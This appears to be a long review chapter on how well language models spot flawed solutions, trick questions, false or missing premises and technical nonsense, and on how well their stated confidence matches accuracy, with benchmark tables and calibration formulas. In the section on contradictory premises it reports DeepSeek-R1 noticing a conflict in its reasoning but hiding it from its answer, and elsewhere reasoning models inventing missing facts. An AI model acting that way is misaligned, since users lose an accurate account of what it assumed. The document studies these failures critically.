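A model can correctly reject a solution for the wrong reason, for example because its own answer was different. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored the verdict and the explanation separately. The dataset contains long solutions and arguments in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts identified the flaws. Another language model judged whether each explanation matched the expert's.

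The table gives the results for 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct solution and a deliberately misleading one.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Flaw correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 68.1% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 74.9% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.7% | 95.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.1% | 92.1% | 65.4% |
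| o3-mini | 55.5% | 95.8% | 61.8% |

GPT-4o rejected three quarters of the flawed solutions but identified the flaw in only 41%, so it gave the wrong reason for nearly half of its correct rejections. The reasoning model o3-mini did better on both measures, but it also rejected 44.5% of the correct solutions. One likely reason is that the questions are hard, and a model that gets the answer wrong itself will reject a correct solution.

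The highest possible score for identifying flaws is also below 100%. Even a model that could compare the flawed solution with the correct one agreed with the expert about the first error only 73.8% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which saw only one solution at a time, scored almost as high.

Recchia and colleagues also compared the models with people. On medical exam questions, individual clinicians rejected 44.4% of the flawed answers and identified the flaw in 34.4%. o3-mini rejected 78.1% and identified the flaw in 66.2%, without rejecting any correct answers. Llama 3.3 also accepted every correct answer but identified the flaw in only 5% of the wrong ones. The clinicians could search the internet and typically spent about half an hour on each question. But the researchers had mostly chosen questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and the clinicians saw its argument for the wrong answer while deciding.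 The researchers note that a panel of clinicians might have done better.

People still clearly outperformed the models on Lojban, a language that relatively few texts use. An expert correctly judged 92.3% of sentences in arguments about its grammar, compared with 83.7% for the best model. Perhaps the models do well in medicine partly because they were trained on so much text about it.

Both people and models did badly when an argument reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. In one part of the test, each argument correctly judged whether a computer program worked but misdescribed the program. o3-mini identified the problem in 23.6% of these arguments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 19.0%, and expert programmers in 26.4%. The low human score suggests that the programmers disagreed about what counted as the flaw. It also fits the researchers' view that a flaw is easier to find when the conclusion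 is wrong, because the reader then knows there must be one.

In both FindTheFlaws and ProcessBench, the model is told to look for errors. *MMPCBench* (2026) objects that tests like ProcessBench measure whether a model follows that instruction, not whether it questions what a user gives it on its own initiative. The Delphi report on critical thinking distinguishes the skill from the disposition to use it, and in those terms both tests measure only the skill.

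## Trick questions, irrelevant details and false premises

Users seldom ask a model to check their questions for errors, so it has to notice and point out faults without a hint. Researchers test this with two broad kinds of question. The first kind has a right answer but also something that leads away from it, such as a tempting wrong answer or an irrelevant detail. The second kind has no right answer, because information is missing or a premise is false. Models have improved a lot on the first kind. Results on the second kind vary widely between developers, and some reasoning models do worse than the models they were built from.

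### Tempting wrong answers

Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to measure whether people check the first answer that occurs to them. In one of its puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave language models 150 new questions modelled on the three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, and 50 questions with a false premise that is easy to overlook, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. The last GPT-3 model before ChatGPT answered 10.5% of the 200 questions correctly, and it gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7% of the mathematical ones. ChatGPT got 79.5% right and GPT-4 got 97%. GPT-4 gave tempting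 wrong answers only to false-premise questions, on 8% of them.

GPT-3's failures had little to do with missing knowledge or weak arithmetic. When the researchers simplified the bat-and-ball questions by removing the phrase "more than", GPT-3 got every one right. It also had the knowledge needed to spot all 50 false premises. Telling it to check for untrue assumptions raised its score on the false-premise questions from 26% to 58%, and giving it 45 solved examples raised its overall score to 77.5%, close to ChatGPT's.

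Models older and smaller than GPT-3 mostly gave wrong answers other than the tempting one, so the human-like mistake first appeared and then disappeared as models became more capable. Hagendorff and Fabi doubt that OpenAI trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 on these puzzles, and think general training in step-by-step reasoning more likely explains the improvement. But the three original puzzles are famous, and a model can apply a memorised method to a reworded puzzle of the same form. The result shows that these particular traps stopped working, but not that GPT-4 resisted traps in general.

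### Irrelevant details

In 2023, Shi and colleagues made GSM-IC, a version of the school mathematics test GSM8K. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes it as adding plausible sentences that are irrelevant to the answer. These sentences often caused models to make mistakes.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, a set of math word problems with irrelevant details added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and the small model Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for the small Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail helped some of them considerably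 but didn't help others.

Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models match problems to familiar patterns instead of reasoning about them. They also suggested a more ordinary cause: the models' training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. A habit of using every number given works on almost any school exam. Subtracting five kiwis because they are small is still a mistake, but a model could make it while reasoning correctly about everything else.

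GSM-NoOp was not released, so other researchers could not repeat the test exactly. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, built their own version, along with a control set whose extra sentences had the same length and the same numbers but were less distracting. They traced the failures of Llama 3.3 70B to the stage of its internal computation that determines which operations the problem needs. Some components at that stage pushed towards the wrong operations, and others pushed against them. Strengthening the components that pushed against the wrong operations, with no further training, corrected about half of the failures. Such a model therefore seems to have an orderly method for these problems, with a stage that distracting details easily disrupt, which doesn't fit well with the view that it has no method.

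Irrelevant details lower the accuracy of reasoning models, but by less than they do for other models. *DAGGER* (2026) reports tests on mathematics problems written in Bangla with irrelevant details. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model without reasoning training, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one problem set. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points and used about five times as many tokens as the others. Details about a person or thing related to the subject of the problem lowered accuracy the most. The best model in that comparison was Qwen3-8B, which is small, so these losses probably overstate how easily the leading models of 2026 are distracted.

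### Small rewordings

Changing only the names and numbers in a sound question can also lower a model's score. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 new versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested scored better on the originals than they typically did on the new versions, which suggested that the originals had been in the training data or that the models depended on familiar wording. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

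Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, since a hard problem stays hard when the names change. They therefore gave each template its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a*(template) + *b* × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original)

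The question is then whether *b* differs from zero. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen the ranges to avoid this. The larger numbers explained half of the remaining cases.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. If a model gets 80 of the 100 original problems right, that score alone has a standard error of about four points, so the test can easily miss a small decline. Still, the evidence is too weak to conclude that models in general do much worse when names and numbers change. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the problems with irrelevant details, where the reported losses were far larger.

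An even simpler puzzle says that Alice has four sisters and one brother, and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) reported a "complete reasoning breakdown" in leading models on puzzles of this form. The published version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), has a milder title and adds reasoning models.

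Among models without reasoning training, GPT-4o did best, at 59% on average. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 got about half right, and all the others scored below 40%. Accuracy also varied widely with the numbers of brothers and sisters. GPT-4, for example, was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Models did well when asked instead how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original question. They could count Alice as a girl but often failed to count her as her brother's sister.

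Nezhurina and colleagues say that the versions of the puzzle differ only in their numbers, so a model that understood it should do equally well on all of them. However, in the 2024 list of versions, some mention the brothers first and others the sisters. The wrong number is also more tempting in some versions than in others, and four versions are too few to tell which of these differences matters. The researchers acknowledge that their puzzles lack variety. Getting such an easy question wrong almost every time is still a failure, but these limitations make its cause less certain.

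They also found a possible case of contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved the original puzzle almost perfectly but did badly on a similar, not yet published puzzle about Alice and a brother called Bob. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern after they trained it on the original. The comparison suggests contamination, but the original had been public for only about a month when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, leaving little time for it to enter the training data.

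For reasoning models, the team used newer variants. In one of these, friends replace the brothers and sisters:

| Model | Correct on the friends puzzle | Correct on MATH-500, a set of harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 69.8% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.8% | 97.3% |
| o1-mini | 52.9% | 90.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 53.7% | 94.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.3% | 94.3% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B almost never solved the friends puzzle, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek trained in a similar way, solved it about half the time. High scores on hard mathematics evidently don't guarantee success on an easy puzzle. Reasoning models still clearly outperformed the largest models without reasoning training, which averaged below 20% across the newer variants. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, both reasoning models, scored above 70%, and their scores varied little between versions. Both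 are old by late 2026 standards, so the puzzle is weak evidence of a lasting defect.

### Missing information

If a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, a model should ask for the dog's weight, because the dose can't be calculated without it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary information, while others have a false premise, have no known answer, or depend on personal opinion. Earlier tests mostly covered one kind each, such as multiple-choice questions with no correct option.

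The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Abstaining includes asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Reasoning training made two models abstain 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The drop occurred even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved their accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then calculated with it.

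Both of these models learned by imitating the written reasoning of other models, so the 24% figure doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a family of open models, provides better evidence because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to answer every question definitively. This is plausible, since a model gains nothing by abstaining if every training problem has a solution.

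Giving one of the reasoning models more reasoning tokens raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The results for o1 were mixed. The software forced the two open models to answer once they had used up their reasoning tokens, so they may have answered some questions they would otherwise have declined. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) made both kinds of model abstain more often, without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions.

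### Contradictory premises

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCBench, a test made up of 1,200 faulty mathematics problems. Half contain a contradiction, such as stating that 10% of a library's books are in German and later that 20% are. The other half contain an error in a worked solution. Each problem comes in two forms, one with an instruction to check the premises and one without. A model gets credit only if it identifies the specific fault.

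| Model | Fault mentioned without instruction | Fault mentioned when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

The last five are reasoning models. In agreement with the AbstentionBench result, DeepSeek-R1 objected about half as often as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. But three Qwen3 models objected more often with reasoning on than off, and the largest model's rate rose from 24.7% to 35.3%. Reasoning training therefore doesn't always make a model less critical, and its effect must depend on the details of the training.

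Some models detect the contradiction but leave it out of their answers. In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn, a skein is 364 yards, and Mariah uses 182 yards, although a quarter of a skein would be 91. DeepSeek-R1 returned to the conflict several times in its chain of thought, then discarded the fraction and gave an answer that didn't mention the conflict. The user could not tell from the answer that the model had picked one of two incompatible facts.

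The length of the answers suggests that this was not rare. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 956 tokens when the premises were sound and 2,590 when they were faulty. When told to check the premises, it wrote only 1,014. The model probably used the extra tokens trying to make sense of the contradiction, and the instruction let it stop.

Li and colleagues did not test the instruction to check on sound problems, so the scores don't show how often it leads models to object when nothing is wrong.

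### Nonsense in technical language

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench uses questions that sound expert but mean nothing. One example, given in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, is how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. The second version has 100 questions. Gostev's project page, *BullshitBench v2*, lists 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge or accepted nonsense.

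Arena, which published an account of the benchmark, reported these rates of clear pushback in early 2026:

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 12% |

With 100 questions, chance could explain the difference between the two Gemini models but not Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead. In May 2026, Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Whether that is a poor result depends on how one counts the partial challenges.

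An unsigned analysis, *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, objects that the grades combine noticing the nonsense with refusing to engage with it. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term but then proposed a way to measure it, and all three judges gave it zero. The objection is right about what the score measures, but the grading rule is reasonable. A user who asks about an invented medical concept and receives a treatment plan based on it may well act on the plan, even if the response began by questioning the concept.

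The critique's own figures also suggest that the problem has a limited effect on the ranking. A crude search for explicit signs of recognition, such as "not a real concept", found them in 6% of the replies graded as accepted nonsense. The same search missed two-thirds of the clear pushbacks. If it missed the same proportion in the failed replies, the true figure would be about 18%, and most failed replies would still contain no sign that the model had noticed the nonsense. Giving partial credit for the 6% would raise DeepSeek's average from 0.43 to 0.48 out of 2, compared with Anthropic's 1.36.

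One of the three judges is a Claude model, which could favour Anthropic's models. According to the critique, the Claude judge marked Anthropic's models 0.045 points lower, on a 2-point scale, than the other two judges did. The GPT judge showed more favouritism, marking OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the others did. Removing the Claude judge would therefore raise the average score of Anthropic's models slightly and that of OpenAI's models a little more. All three judges might still favour the same style of reply, and only human graders could rule that out.

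More reasoning often lowered the score. Of 25 comparisons between settings of the same model, reasoning helped in eight, hurt in eleven and made no clear difference in six. Scores fell by an average of about 0.1 points out of 2 for OpenAI's and Google's models and 0.27 for Moonshot's Kimi models, while Anthropic's rose slightly. The critique attributes part of this to length, because reasoning lengthened replies from most non-Anthropic models and the judges penalise a reply in which the answer outweighs the objection. But the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.38. The replies could also be longer because the models failed, since answering a nonsensical question takes more words than objecting to it.

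A more serious gap is that all 100 questions are nonsense. A model that objected to every question would score 100%, so the benchmark can't show whether the best models also recognise when a strange question makes sense. Adding an equal number of strange but sensible questions would be a straightforward improvement.

### Whether models fail to notice or fail to object

A model might accept a faulty question because it can't recognise the fault, because it doesn't check, or because it notices the fault and answers anyway. The PCBench instruction helps to separate the first explanation from the other two. o4-mini missed or ignored 96% of the faults without the instruction and about 26% with it, so at least 70 percentage points of its failures can't be due to inability. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o is 46 points, and it still missed many faults when instructed to look for them.

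The instruction can't separate the other two explanations, because it both draws the model's attention to the premises and invites it to object. To separate them, researchers have to examine what happens before the model answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed more doubt in their chains of thought than in their final answers. But counting those doubts as abstentions also made the models appear to abstain on more answerable questions. Reasoning models express doubt about many things, so a "wait" in the chain of thought is weak evidence that the model has recognised a particular fault.

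Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five small open reasoning models on mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. They gave that answer for only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems in the main comparison, so a lack of permission to say "I don't know" can't fully explain the failures. In some failures the model invented an answer, and in others it kept repeating its reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

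The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts where the model had been repeating itself, it now correctly said that it didn't know. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the model often could, but that request reveals that the problem has a fault. A third test avoided this by using a simple classifier, called a probe, trained to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones using only the model's internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models.

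Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the models "err knowingly" goes a little too far, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. They also found that the models were less confident in "I don't know" during failed attempts than during successful ones. That looks more like a weak suspicion than suppressed knowledge.

The models' internal signs that a problem was unsolvable were still strong enough to be useful. When the researchers monitored this activity and encouraged the models to abstain at the right moment, Qwen3-14B's abstention rate on unsolvable problems rose from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell by only 1.5 points. For the smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, abstention rose from 21% to 74% and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Most of the original failures to abstain came from not acting on these signs, and the rest may be cases where there were none.

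## Stated confidence compared with accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if the model states low confidence in it, because the user then knows to check it. Early studies found that models stated high confidence in most of their answers, right or wrong. Newer models score better on the usual measure of this problem. But the score also improves when an overconfident model simply gets more answers right, so a better score doesn't always mean that a model has become better at judging which of its answers are right.

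### Measures of calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90% confidence on 60 of them and 60% confidence on the other 40. It gets 42 of the first 60 right, which is only 70%, so it is overconfident on those questions. It gets 24 of the other 40 right, which is exactly the 60% it stated, so its confidence there is perfectly calibrated.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, typically ten, and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, with more weight for fuller bins:

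ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The root-mean-square form gives large gaps more weight by squaring each gap before averaging and then taking the square root. Its value here is √(0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0²), or about 0.15. Leaderboards often use percentage points, so 0.12 becomes 12.

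Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, here 0.78 − 0.66 = 0.12. It equals ECE in this case only because the model is never underconfident. If a model were overconfident by 20 points on half its answers and underconfident by 20 points on the other half, its overall overconfidence would be zero but its ECE would be 0.2.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares the model in the example with one that has the same accuracy but always gives 66% confidence.

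| Measure | Model in the example | Model that always gives 66% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.12 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.15 | 0 |
| Overconfidence | 0.12 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.224 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The second model has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out this flaw in ECE and add that its value changes with the choice of bins. The Brier score is harder to game because it is lowest only when the confidence in each answer matches that answer's true chance of being right.

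They consider AUROC less useful in practice because it ignores whether stated confidence matches accuracy. That seems too harsh, because a user who knows from past results that a model is right 70% of the time when it says "90%" can correct for the difference, but nobody can tell from a constant 66% which answers are wrong.

### Ways to obtain a confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of a letter. For longer answers, the right measure is less clear, because the probability of one answer is split between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Token probabilities also stop being a useful measure of confidence after a chain of thought, because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next C is almost certain, however doubtful the reasoning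 was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues used a variant called P(True). They showed the model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability the model assigned to the token "true".

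The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage, or for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". This works with any model, and stated confidence is what users see. But the answer depends on how the question is worded. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that o3's root-mean-square calibration error on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 24 points to 9 when they asked it to explain its confidence, even though it never gave the explanation.

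Researchers can also estimate confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten answers are the same, the confidence is 70%. Han and colleagues cite evidence that this method is better calibrated on short factual questions, but they rejected it for hard reasoning tests because it would have taken about 100 times as much computation. The method also can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

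### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows in a pair of graphs that further training made GPT-4's calibration worse. OpenAI tested the model before and after that training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and compared the probability it assigned to each of the four options with how often options given that probability were right. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so accuracy wasn't the reason for the change.

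A likely explanation is what each stage of training rewards. A base model learns to predict text, and it is penalized if it gives a 90% probability to a continuation that occurs only 70% of the time. Training on human preferences has no such penalty. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation with three versions of one small model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example replies were both better calibrated than a third version, which had also been trained on preferences.

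That paper also reports that base models are calibrated at the level of meaning: the total probability a model gives to all wordings of an answer matches how often that answer is correct. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, but chain-of-thought reasoning can break the calibration. The proposed reason is that calibration requires the model to have an estimate of how likely each answer is before it starts writing, and a model that still has to work out the answer doesn't have one.

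*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated OpenAI's comparison on six pairs of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On MMLU, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' token probabilities was 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the instruction-tuned versions in their normal chat format. Most of the increase remained when the researchers removed the chat format, so the training was the main cause. Accuracy rose by about five points.

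A model can be better calibrated than its predecessor despite this damage. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to US medical licensing exam questions a probability of about 96%, they were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Instruction tuning distorts token probabilities, so researchers began asking models for their confidence directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise two early studies of this method. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was still too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express certainty.

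Later comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities disagree. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found it far worse in the six open models, with an average ECE of 0.61 in chat format. Much of that error comes from the study's design, because the models were asked about each of the four options separately and their percentages for one question added up to well over 100%, which is impossible for token probabilities. The base models also did badly when asked for percentages, with an average ECE of 0.39, so instruction tuning can't be the only reason stated confidence is unreliable.

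### Humanity's Last Exam

Developers now publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The longest public record of stated confidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in early 2025. It has 2,500 expert-level questions on subjects from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and the organisers report the root-mean-square calibration error.

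*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' account in *Nature*, reports accuracies of 2.7% to 8.5% and calibration errors of 73 to 89 points for five models from before the benchmark's release. In August 2025, calibration errors on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard ranged from 34 to 89 points. By December 2026, the leader on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39 points. The runner-up had an accuracy of 46.5% and the lowest error on the page, 20 points. The other errors listed for the top twelve ranged from 38 to 57 points.

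The high calibration errors at launch are largely due to how the organisers chose the questions. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple choice, had done no better than guessing on average. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 80% confidence on 1,000 questions would get about 800 right. If the organisers kept only the 200 it got wrong, its accuracy on those would be zero despite its 80% confidence, an error of 80 points. The launch figures therefore don't show how overconfident those models were on ordinary questions. The selection affects later models less because they weren't used in it, though they may share some of the older models' mistakes.

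The fall in errors since then is also hard to interpret, because a model's error can shrink without its confidence becoming more informative. A model that always gives 90% confidence has an error of 87 points at 3% accuracy and 45 points at 45% accuracy. The table compares each reported error with the error the model would have had if it had always given 90%. The figures for Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from an encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale AI's results from February 2026.

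| Model | Accuracy | Reported error | Error if it always gave 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 87 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 82 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 70 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50 | 44 |
| Runner-up, December 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 44 |
| Leader, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 35 |

The December leader and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than they would have by stating 90% confidence on every answer, so their higher accuracy explains their whole advantage over GPT-4o. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat better than they would have with a constant 90%, and o3 and the December runner-up did much better.

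On a test this hard, however, a model can beat a constant 90% just by giving lower numbers. When Han and colleagues replaced each of o3's confidence scores with a random number from 0 to 100, the error was 36 points, compared with 34 for o3's own scores, and the difference wasn't significant. Random numbers cut o1's error from 83 points to 45. Han and colleagues also plotted o3's accuracy at each level of confidence and saw no clear relation between the two.

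The runner-up's calibration error of 20 is more promising, since random confidence scores would give roughly 25 to 30 at its accuracy. But a model with the same accuracy that stated 46% confidence on every answer would have an error close to zero, so calibration error alone doesn't show whether the runner-up's confidence is higher when it is right. A measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, would show this, but the leaderboard doesn't report one.

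Some of the answer keys are probably wrong too. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that confidently gives the true answer when the key is wrong is marked wrong and counts as overconfident. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the exam, so these mistakes would affect about 5% of it. That is far too little to explain errors of 40 or 50 points.

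The published calibration errors may be slightly too low. The model o1 had a mean confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8%, a gap of 85 points. Its root-mean-square calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, but the reported figure is 83 points.

### Easy questions, hard questions and life expectancy

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, most of which are much easier than Humanity's Last Exam. Five were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six, which the researchers call chat models, were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All 11 date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

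Overall, the models gave 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. The gap of nine points depends on the mix of questions, as averages across the 11 models show:

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
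| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

On the two easiest sets, the models were underconfident. The average for LSAT-AR combines two very different groups. Four models solved at least 95% of the puzzles, and three of those had an ECE of 0.05 or less. The other seven solved between 29% and 45% but gave confidences of 64% to 90%. Overconfidence was mostly a problem among models that did poorly on the task.

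Psychologists also find this pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect. It can be explained simply by confidence changing too little with difficulty. Suppose a model's accuracy ranges from 50% on hard questions to 100% on easy ones, but its confidence ranges only from 62% to 87%. It will be 12 points overconfident on the hard questions and 13 points underconfident on the easy ones. Confidence also can't exceed accuracy by much when accuracy is near 100%. Han and colleagues found the same reversal in o3, whose mean confidence was 35 points above its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam and 13 points below it on GSM8K.

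Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The model learns that an American man or woman has lived to at least a certain age. It guesses the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the correct probability. For a person aged *a*, a guess *g* and a margin *r*, it is

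*p* = Σ *S*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ, summed over ages *i* from *g* − *r* to *g* + *r*,

where *S*ᵢ is the chance that someone aged *a* lives to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Most calibration tests can compare confidence only with the share of right answers in a group. LifeEval gives a correct probability for every single question.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. The average results for the two types of model were very different:

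| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that the guess is within the margin | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence per point of added difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

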